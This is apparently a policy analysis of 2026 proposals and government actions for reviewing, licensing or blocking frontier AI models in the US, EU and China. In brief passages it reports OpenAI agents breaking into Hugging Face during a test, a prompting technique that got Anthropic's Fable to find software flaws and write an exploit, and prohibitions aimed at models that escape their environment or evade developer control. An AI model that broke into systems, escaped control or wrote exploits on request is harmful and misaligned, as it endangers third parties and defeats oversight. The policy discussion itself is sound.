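The campaign group ControlAI wants much tighter control. Its paper *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes turning public testing institutes such as UK AISI into independent regulators that issue three kinds of licence.

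A developer would need a training licence for any run above 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the Senate bill. It would have to present detailed plans for reducing the risks, including procedures for shutting down a system if the risk became unacceptable. Cloud providers and data centres would need a compute licence if they operated above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, and would have to track their hardware and check who their customers were. Companies that build products on a licensed model would need an application licence, which would be approved automatically unless the product significantly increased the model's capabilities. This is one answer to the problem of modified models, although somebody would still have to judge which increases were significant.

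The compute licence would cover even relatively small data centres. A data centre at the threshold of 10¹⁷ FLOP per second would take more than three years to perform the 10²⁵ FLOP that trigger a training licence. A Senate bill from the previous Congress, reproduced in AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), defined a covered data centre as one with a capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second, which at full speed could do the same work in about 28 hours. ControlAI's lower threshold would make it harder for a developer to avoid the rules by dividing a run among smaller sites, but the regulator would have many more facilities to license.

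ControlAI would also prohibit any system that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, escapes its designated environment or improves other AI systems, regardless of how much computation was used to train it. Read literally, the last prohibition would outlaw work that leading developers already do with their models.

An AI Safety Board would set the thresholds and could order a model shut down. For breaches of the prohibitions, the regulator could revoke licences, delete systems and pursue developers under criminal law. The proposal doesn't mention a deadline for decisions or a right of appeal, which would both be important to a company whose product the regulator could delete.

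### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026 (Targeted News Service). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says the act would create a full licensing regime, in which developers of advanced models need approval before releasing them, and that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing.

A new regulator in the Commerce Department would run the system. Smith had considered both Commerce and Energy for AI licensing. Commerce had experience with export controls and already housed the US testing institute, while Energy had the national laboratories and authority over nuclear secrets. Smith thought technical staff, money and above all speed would matter more than the choice of department.

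The new regulator would rely on independent verification organisations instead of testing models itself. Schiff had supported a similar idea in September, when he called truly independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). The arrangement is not unusual, since the FDA also judges evidence that others have gathered. But the FDA can rely on long-established standards for drug trials, and AI evaluation has few comparable ones. The verifiers would also need protection from commercial pressure, especially if developers could choose which of them to hire.

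The approval that Hashim and colleagues describe applies to release. They contrast it with the SAFE AI Act, a rival draft that would give the government the power to block models and have government evaluators test them before internal use as well as before release. They also report that the MONITOR Act would not override stronger state laws, so a developer with federal approval might still be unable to offer its model in some states. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and Schiff will have to reintroduce the bill unless both chambers pass it in the month that remains.

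## Regimes that fall between testing and licensing

Most of the AI bills and proposals of 2026 would give the government more power than a testing body has and less than a licensing authority has. Their names are a poor guide to how much. A compulsory evaluation can leave a developer as free to release its model as a voluntary one would, and a bill under which no official ever tests a model can still let a cabinet secretary halt one within days. It helps to ask the same four questions about each regime:

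1. Must the developer submit the model, and to whom?
2. Can the state stop the release?
3. What happens if the state has said nothing by the deadline?
4. Who has to prove what?

For a pure testing body such as UK AISI, the answer to the first two questions is no, silence has no legal effect, and nobody has to prove anything. A full licence reverses each answer.

Two regimes can both let the government refuse and still differ in what happens if it doesn't respond. Suppose a lease allows a dog only with the landlord's written consent. If the landlord never answers the tenant's letter, the tenant can't get a dog. If the lease instead gives the landlord 14 days to object and the landlord never answers, the tenant can get one on the fifteenth day. This difference matters for AI because regulators may well be slow, given how few people CAISI has.

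### OpenAI's blueprint: a compulsory test that cannot block

On 2 June 2026 OpenAI published a plan for federal legislation. Later that month Khan (2026) annotated the plan provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organisation.

OpenAI proposed requiring the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would examine what the model could do, how well its safeguards worked and how much risk remained. It could recommend changes but not approve or block the release, which would remain the developer's decision. The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and explain how it had responded to them.

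Congress would also set a deadline. If CAISI missed it for lack of staff, hardware or anything else, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI did not propose a number of days or say whether the count would pause while a developer answered CAISI's questions. The requirement would take effect only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity.

Khan objects that an evaluator that cannot withhold permission is not really a gate, and describes the arrangement as "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". A developer that ignored CAISI would risk its reputation at once and a lawsuit later. Khan thinks this is enough for most purposes but weakest against catastrophes, since neither a published warning nor a court judgment would undo a biological attack.

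The deadline adds to the problem, because the requirement would constrain developers least when CAISI was busiest. Khan suggests funding CAISI in proportion to the number of models it has to test, or replacing automatic release with a time-limited extension. An earlier House draft implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its present budget. Even with that much money, Khan expects shortages of experts and classified computing facilities. Computing power is a smaller worry, since running a model for tests costs far less than training it.

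Khan also doubts that the parts of the plan could take effect in a workable order. OpenAI wanted Congress to override state laws on the same risks, and Congress could do so immediately. But the blueprint does not define "severe risk", and researchers have no agreed measure of loss of control or of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI. CAISI would have to develop these measures with the companies it would apply them to. If Congress overrode the state laws first, the state rules could be gone for years before the federal ones worked.

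These criticisms seem right, but the blueprint would still change current practice, in which developers receive CAISI's findings privately. A company would find it awkward to publish a government warning that its new model could help someone make a pathogen and then launch the model the same day. Nobody knows how often that awkwardness would deter a launch. Khan also grants that OpenAI had a legitimate reason not to put a single government censor between a company and the public.

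### Anthropic's framework: blocking on an evaluator's finding

Eight days after OpenAI, Anthropic published its own framework, which Khan calls "a sharply different answer" to the question of blocking. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that transparency was no longer sufficient. The company cited Claude Mythos Preview as evidence of how fast the risks were growing. The model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser.

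The full framework proposed by Anthropic (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development annually. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* expected this to include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta. The financial thresholds would exempt universities and start-ups. They would also exempt a small company that found a cheap way to train a dangerous model, and Anthropic acknowledged that a threshold based on capabilities might make sense as training costs fall.

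Each covered developer would test its own models for the four severe risks that most proposals cover, including biological weapons and automated AI research. It would publish a system card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks, whenever it released a model that was materially more capable or less protected than its earlier ones. It would also publish a report on the risks of its models as a whole at least every six months.

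An independent evaluator, which need not be the government, would then review the unredacted version of that report and publish its own view of the risk. The developer would have to give the evaluator access to its most capable models. The framework asks developers to engage an evaluator "regularly" but does not make each release wait for a review.

The government's power to block comes in after that. Anthropic offered lawmakers a set of options, and in the main one an agency could act in four cases:

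- The developer had not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the work properly.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines or a ban on releasing further models until the developer had fixed the problem. In extreme cases it could restrict a model already in use.

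Anthropic suggested several limits on this power. Under one, which it called "cabined discretion", the agency could not act on its own assessment of the risk. For example, even if the agency's biologists were certain that an evaluator had misread an experiment, the agency could not act if the evaluator was well qualified and had enough time and access, and the developer agreed with its reading. Under another option, the agency would have to ask a court to impose any penalty, with a fast track or temporary measures for imminent dangers.

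These limits protect a company from an official with a grudge or a weak grasp of the science. They also make the regime depend heavily on evaluators, and Anthropic conceded that the supply of evaluators is not yet mature. It recognised that developers might choose the most lenient evaluator, and suggested that government agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. It also said that government evaluators could eventually replace private ones, which would remove much of the difficulty.

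In October Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Developers could pay their evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

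An Anthropic spokesperson said that the draft represented the framework's proposals, but the draft's conditions for blocking are much narrower than the framework's. The framework would allow action over a significant risk that was not imminent, or even over a missing report. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model.

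The word "imminent" matters most for biology. A person with a model's help might need a year to make a biological weapon, so the danger could be grave on the day of release without being imminent in the ordinary sense. The FRONTIER Act also uses the word but defines it more loosely, as "present or impending".

### The FRONTIER Act: permission by default, with an emergency stop

The version of the FRONTIER Act introduced on 23 July has three sponsors from each party (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It would sort developers into tiers by size, with the top tier limited to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Only these companies would need a licensed private verifier, which could see their records and unredacted documents at any time (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). A verifier that concluded that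 a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would judge whether a company's precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Anthropic's framework does not weigh benefits against risk, so a model that promised great medical advances but carried a significant risk of catastrophe might satisfy a verifier and still be open to blocking under Anthropic's framework. The bill would let verifiers choose their methods, subject to the department's approval. FAI praises this flexibility because technical standards written into law would soon be out of date. Hashim and colleagues view it less favorably, as a lack of binding federal safety standards.

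Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer would publish a report on a model before or at launch. The launch would go ahead unless the Secretary stopped it with an emergency order.

The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The definition of catastrophe uses the same thresholds as Anthropic's draft: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Secretary then normally gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this step if the danger is too immediate to wait.

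A provisional order can follow, even if nobody has prepared a technical assessment. It takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from that request to hold the hearing and decide. The Secretary has to show that the order is supported by "adequate evidence," a phrase that the bill's definitions do not explain. The Secretary, or a hearing officer the Secretary appoints, also decides whether that evidence is adequate.

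To keep the model off the market for longer, the Secretary has to make a written finding and issue a final order. The order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which has to set a timetable within 10 days. The order stays in force unless the court suspends it. With a narrow exception, no court can review a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one.

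This power is in some respects broader than a release licence, because it also covers development and internal use. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, an order would also apply to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company could not avoid the order by distilling the model into a new one. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day.

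But somebody has to notice the danger first, perhaps the verifier, an employee, or a developer reporting an incident. A licensing authority would see every covered model as part of its ordinary work. The bill's coverage also has a weakness, because officials could raise the 10²⁶ threshold by regulation but would have no power under the bill to lower it. If training became more efficient, increasingly dangerous models would fall below the threshold, and only Congress could lower it to cover them.

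Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues report that the new version keeps the private verifiers and the power to block but no longer overrides stronger state laws. That is a large change, because the July text would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covered. States have been active in those areas, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that they kept passing AI laws while the Trump administration tried to clear away regulation. The bill also appears to have lost its leading Republican because of the revision. Representative Jay Obernolte, who introduced the July version, is still in talks with Trahan but has not formally joined the new version.

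### The SAFE AI Act and the Senate proposals

On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would come closer to a licence than the FRONTIER Act does. Hashim and colleagues report that under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside the AI companies, models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

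The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve, or how much computing power and other resources go into developing them. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight of that work, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. No other American proposal discussed here goes that far.

The sponsors describe something more limited. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs spoke of "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Maloy said companies should be able to show they had done the necessary work before their systems went into wide use. A law based on Jacobs's phrase would let companies release models unless the government objected, while one based on Maloy's statement could block release until the company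 had shown it had done that work. The final text could do both, and Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the wording.

The timing of the SAFE AI Act's provisions may matter as much as their wording. The Secretary's emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Until then, the Act would work much like the FRONTIER Act, providing an emergency stop with little routine testing.

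In the Senate, Mark Warner's bill would give the government 45 days of access to a model, compared with 30 days in the June executive order. Access alone does not give the government the power to block a release. Unless a law also lets somebody act on what the testers find, the developer can release the model when the 45 days end.

A draft by Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar deals with blocking models and would let developers challenge the government in court after a model is blocked. The public couldn't use the model during the case. Anthropic's court option would instead require the government to sue before blocking a model, so the public could use it until the court ruled. The difference is important because a six-month case can decide whether a model succeeds commercially, whoever wins.

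### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts heavy duties on developers but does not require them to get approval before releasing a model. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet this threshold, often before training is finished. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

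The Commission's AI Office supervises these duties. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice also promise to send the office a report on each such model around the time of its release. The office may comment, but the company doesn't have to wait for a reply.

The Act gave the Commission power to enforce these rules from 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents and, if it is still unsure, evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can require further safeguards if its evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. Where necessary, it can ask the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it from the European market. A company that does not comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

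The Commission can therefore block a model without showing that a catastrophe is imminent. But the steps take time, and the model may be in use throughout, so this power is much weaker against open-weight models.

### China

China's rules work much more like a licence than the notification scheme they resemble on paper. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

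The filing procedure comes from older rules on recommendation algorithms, which require a company to file within ten working days after its service starts and give the regulator 30 working days to record a complete filing. For generative AI, however, regulators in practice expect the company to complete its filing before the public launch. They review the company's assessment and can test the model themselves. A company that hears nothing therefore waits to launch, even though the older rules seem to allow it to launch before filing.

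Unlike most American proposals, the Chinese system has pass marks. In a 2024 technical document, China's cybersecurity standards committee told companies to write at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of the model's sampled answers had to be acceptable. The committee also set a minimum refusal rate for forbidden questions and a maximum refusal rate for harmless ones.

China's tests mostly check the content of answers for problems such as violations of "core socialist values", discrimination and infringements of privacy. A model could pass them and still be very good at finding flaws in software. The rules also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so they leave out most internal use. China shows that a government can make AI companies wait for approval, which sceptics of licensing sometimes doubt, but it is much weaker evidence that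 approval reduces severe risks from models.

### The answers compared

| Regime | Must the developer submit the model? | Can the state stop the release? | If the state says nothing | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI and CAISI | No | No | The developer may release | Nobody has to prove anything |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Yes, to CAISI before release | No | The developer may release once the deadline passes | The developer only has to publish CAISI's findings and its response |
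| Anthropic's framework | Yes, to an independent evaluator at regular intervals | Yes, in four defined cases and perhaps only through a court | The developer may release | The agency has to show that one of the four cases applies |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | The largest developers only, to a licensed verifier | Yes, by emergency order | The developer may release, and existing orders lapse | The Secretary has to show adequate evidence of imminent catastrophic risk |
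| SAFE AI Act draft | Yes, to government evaluators | Yes | Depends on the final text | The model has to meet government standards |
| EU AI Act | Only if the Commission asks, though notification is compulsory | Yes, including by recall | The developer may release | The developer has to assess its risks; the Commission has to justify its demands |
| China's filing rules | Yes, for public services that could influence opinion | Yes, in practice | The developer waits, in practice | The developer has to show that the model passes content tests |
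| A full licence | Yes | Yes | Release remains unlawful | The developer has to show that it meets the requirements |

Five of the six regimes between the testing bodies and the full licence give the state some way to stop a release, but only China's clearly requires the developer to wait for a decision before releasing. The American proposals therefore differ from a licence mainly in what happens when officials are undecided, which will often be the case with a new technology.

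### One disputed test under four regimes

Suppose a large American developer has trained a new model using 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In an uplift study, 40 volunteers tried to plan a hazardous laboratory procedure. Nine of the 20 who used the model produced a workable plan, compared with four of the 20 who had only internet search. The developer correctly points out that a gap this size could easily arise by chance in such small groups. Government biologists think the effect is real and want a bigger study, which would take months. The developer has added a filter for dangerous biology questions and is ready to launch on day 0.

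Under OpenAI's blueprint, the developer decides whether to launch once CAISI finishes testing or the deadline passes. Suppose Congress has set a deadline of 30 days, and the developer submits the model on day 0. If CAISI finishes on day 28 and recommends waiting for the bigger study, the developer can publish the recommendation, explain why it disagrees and launch that day. If CAISI hasn't finished by day 30, the developer can launch then.

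Under the EU AI Act, the developer again decides for itself to launch in Europe on day 0. It notified the Commission months ago, and its risk assessment has to address the study. The AI Office can ask for the data and run its own evaluation. If the evidence supports the biologists, the Commission can demand a stronger filter or have the model withdrawn, but the Act sets no deadline for this.

Under Anthropic's framework, the developer publishes a system card that describes the study and launches the model on day 0. An independent evaluator publishes its review later, say on day 100. If the evaluator agrees that the remaining risk is low, the model stays in use. The agency's discretion is limited, so it cannot act on its own biologists' doubts. If the evaluator finds a significant risk, the agency can go to court, and a judge on a fast track might restrict the model perhaps on day 130, after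 the public has had it for more than four months.

Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the developer launches on day 0 if the Secretary of Commerce does nothing. But suppose the Secretary has heard about the study, has given the developer notice and serves a provisional order on the morning of the launch. The developer asks for a hearing on day 2, and the Secretary takes the full 30 days to decide, until day 32. Nine volunteers against four may not look like adequate evidence of an impending catastrophe. If the Secretary issues no final order, the provisional one lapses a week later, and the developer launches on day 39.

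If the Secretary is convinced and issues a final order on day 32, it lasts until day 122. If the bigger study has arrived by then and confirms the danger, the Secretary can make a new finding and renew the order for up to 90 days. If the study is unfinished, the Secretary has to decide whether the old evidence supports a new finding. If it doesn't, the developer can launch on day 122. Under a licence such as the one in the MONITOR Act, an authority that was still undecided on day 122 could keep waiting unless the law set a deadline.

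## The United States in 2026: a voluntary review that acted like a licence

Congress has passed none of the American bills, but in June 2026 the US government held up new models from two leading developers. It ordered Anthropic to cut off some users, which in practice required cutting off all of them, and it asked OpenAI to delay a public launch. Earlier that month, President Trump had signed an executive order that made government review of new models voluntary. Whether the country nevertheless had a licensing system depends partly on whether either company could have refused without a penalty.

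### Mythos and the abandoned May draft

When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, it did not release the model to the public. The company thought no existing safeguards were sufficient, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic gave access to only a handful of organisations, which used the model for cyber defence in a programme called Project Glasswing.

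No law had required Anthropic to do this, and the next developer might have chosen differently. White House officials soon briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for oversight. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in early May that some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not to have the power to block them.

A draft executive order that leaked later that month followed this approach. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduced the text, which invited developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before sharing them with other partners. The draft also disclaimed any licensing requirement.

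Trump called off the signing at the last minute. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters, adding that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Politico, as cited by Gizmodo, reported that the president's AI adviser David Sacks had raised industry concerns with him the night before. Sacks had argued that companies were already cooperating, that a review could slow them down, and that a voluntary framework might one day become mandatory. Some reports said instead that Trump cancelled because the chief executives he wanted at the ceremony couldn't come. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative leaders had urged Trump to sign.

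### Executive Order 14409

The order Trump signed on 2 June was almost the same. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), found two notable differences. The period of government access fell from 90 days to 30, though some people in the industry had wanted 14, and the secretary of commerce joined the officials whom the drafters of the framework had to consult.

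Much of the order is about protecting government computers. The part on frontier models gave several agencies 60 days to set up two things. One was a classified benchmarking process to test how well models can carry out cyberattacks and other cyber tasks. A model above a certain threshold would count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government systems, would decide which models were covered after consulting other officials.

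The other was a voluntary framework for reviewing those models. A developer could ask whether the framework covered a model it was still building. If so, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days, and the two would then choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive the model early.

The 30 days come before a model's release to the trusted partners. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may then have the model to themselves, so a developer that followed every step might keep it from the public for much longer than 30 days. The tests cover only cyber abilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing pathogens would fall outside the order.

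The order's clause on licensing provides that nothing in the section on frontier models shall "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials therefore can't cite that section as their authority for a licence, but they can still use powers they already have under other laws, which another clause in the Federal Register text expressly leaves intact. A further clause prevents anyone from enforcing the order against the government in court, so a developer that believed the voluntary review had become compulsory would have to base a lawsuit on something other than the order.

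### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks and biology. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours in total helping Anthropic attack Fable's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

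Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the government requiring it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

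The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon. They had found a way to prompt Fable to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic repeated the work with other models. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit.

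Anthropic had an interest in this result, but the claim is specific enough for other laboratories to check. If it is right, attackers lost almost nothing when Fable went offline, because they could get the same help elsewhere. The government didn't publish its own evidence, and it may have had a second reason for its order. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that officials were concerned about Mythos partners with close links to China, apparently including a South Korean telecommunications company. An order about foreign nationals would make more sense as a response to that concern than to a jailbreak that Americans could also use.

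The government didn't publicly name its legal authority either. The most likely source, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that law, the Commerce Department can write privately to a company to say that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has regularly sent such letters to companies that sell chips or chip-making equipment, usually about particular customers in China. A letter covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented. It could cover foreign nationals in the United States because export law treats giving them controlled technology as an export, wherever they are.

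The letter to Anthropic therefore imposed a licence requirement on exporting the model, not on releasing it. Anthropic could have kept serving Americans if it had been able to verify users' nationality. Because it could not, the control on foreign access had the same effect as recalling the model.

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. He reserved the right to revise the requirements if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. "A license is no longer required," he wrote in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The public could use Fable again on 1 July.

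Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Those findings seem to give little reason for the 18 days of controls, though officials may have had classified evidence that supported them.

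In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick cited Anthropic's commitments as the basis for lifting the controls, according to Cyber Security News (2026). The company had agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on release protocols for both current and future models. These promises resemble the conditions a regulator attaches to a licence.

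### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was about to launch new models while Anthropic's were offline. The president's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 while the administration built its testing framework. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

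OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it offered the three GPT-5.6 models, the most capable of which was called Sol, only to a small group of partners. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI sent a list of names to the government, which gave feedback. There were no published criteria for who could be on the list.

OpenAI judged Sol its best model yet for cybersecurity, but short of the company's highest danger level. In tests on the code behind two web browsers, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but didn't produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced the preview but also objected to it, saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders. Sam Altman, OpenAI's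 chief executive, called the limited preview "bad news" and confirmed that the company had planned to open the models to everyone that day.

CAISI tested the models during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a "green light", and OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July. "No such permission is required or granted," a White House official responded in a statement published in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). The official added that the timing and scope of releases were entirely up to the companies.

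The delays were as follows:

| Model and users | Access stopped or postponed | Access began or resumed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, the public | 12 June | 1 July | 19 |
| Mythos 5, approved US institutions | 12 June | 26 June | 14 |
| Mythos 5, other partners | 12 June | After the controls ended on 30 June | At least 18 |
| GPT-5.6, the public | 26 June | 9 July | 13 |

All the delays to public access were shorter than the 30 days in the executive order. A Commerce Department spokesman presented the two weeks it took to restore Mythos as a sign of how fast the government could work, which is fair, since few regulators decide that quickly. But neither company knew at the start how long the delay would last or what would end it. Anthropic also had to withdraw a product that people were already using, which is more disruptive than launching it late.

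### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework in early August. An official confirmed this on 3 August but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The next day, officials presented the document to invited companies at the White House. They didn't let anyone scan or photograph it, so the companies had to work from memory (Axios, *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, 2026).

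Most of what outsiders know comes from Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), which drew on people briefed on those meetings. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a risk to national security, but it doesn't clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". During the 30-day review, a developer has to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log who uses it. If those limits apply to the developer's own staff, the framework restricts internal use, which an ordinary release licence wouldn't restrict. Officials from several agencies conduct the review, and they encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which would reduce the risk of testing one version and releasing another.

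The framework exempts open-weight models, which is a large gap because nobody can recall them once they are released. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials had told companies they were considering extending it to these models. The framework also lacks a process for reporting incidents to the public. That omission became more obvious after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a test of an unreleased system.

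The threshold for coverage is classified, but the framework is not. An official told The Next Web that the White House didn't have to "broadcast" the framework just because it was unclassified. It is reasonable to keep the tests secret, as it is for UK AISI's, but the case for keeping the procedure secret is much weaker. Knowing who will review its model, by when, and what happens if it disagrees doesn't help a company cheat.

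Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. People in the industry told Semafor that companies that hadn't been briefed might not volunteer, because they couldn't read about the review. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown, including which models the framework covered and who had access to it.

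### The September accord and the SI Force

On 29 September, Trump signed a separate accord at the White House with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Webindia123's *Trump signs "morally binding" agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars* (2026).

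*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord does not provide for government review of models, so a company could keep every promise in it and release a model that the government had never seen.

At first the promises had no dates. The administration set up a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and calls it the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, after its new official name for AI. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the task force adopted its charter in mid-October. On 3 December it agreed on deadlines with the six companies.

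By 31 December 2026 each company is supposed to have an internal team monitoring its models' safety, to have hired an external auditor and to have announced a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, noted that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor before the auditor had started work.

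This requirement is lighter than the FRONTIER Act's because the SI Force has not announced any process by which an auditor's finding would lead to a decision about release.

### The argument that this was licensing

Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress analysis that "No single step creates a licensing regime, but together they amount to one." In Conner's view, the administration now sets the standards for new models, chooses who gets them early and decides when the public does. The system depends on the export controls on Anthropic, because every other developer has to assume that the same could happen to its next model. Conner doesn't claim that the controls were necessarily wrong. Another administration might have done the same with Mythos, and Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with public disclosure and court review.

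Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, reached a similar conclusion from the right. Roytburg and Nolan quote him describing an "informal" licensing regime "with no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power or public transparency". In its post of 26 June, the Foundation for American Innovation complained that nobody knew what a developer had to do to get approval. To the foundation, even the administration seemed not to know what safeguards would make it comfortable with the release of a model as capable as Mythos.

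Conner is mainly concerned that one president controls the releases, and Ball that there are no rules. A published statute with an independent regulator would largely address both concerns, but it would also be a real licensing system, or close to one. So not everyone who criticises de facto licensing opposes licensing itself. Anthropic, for example, objected to the order of 12 June but repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

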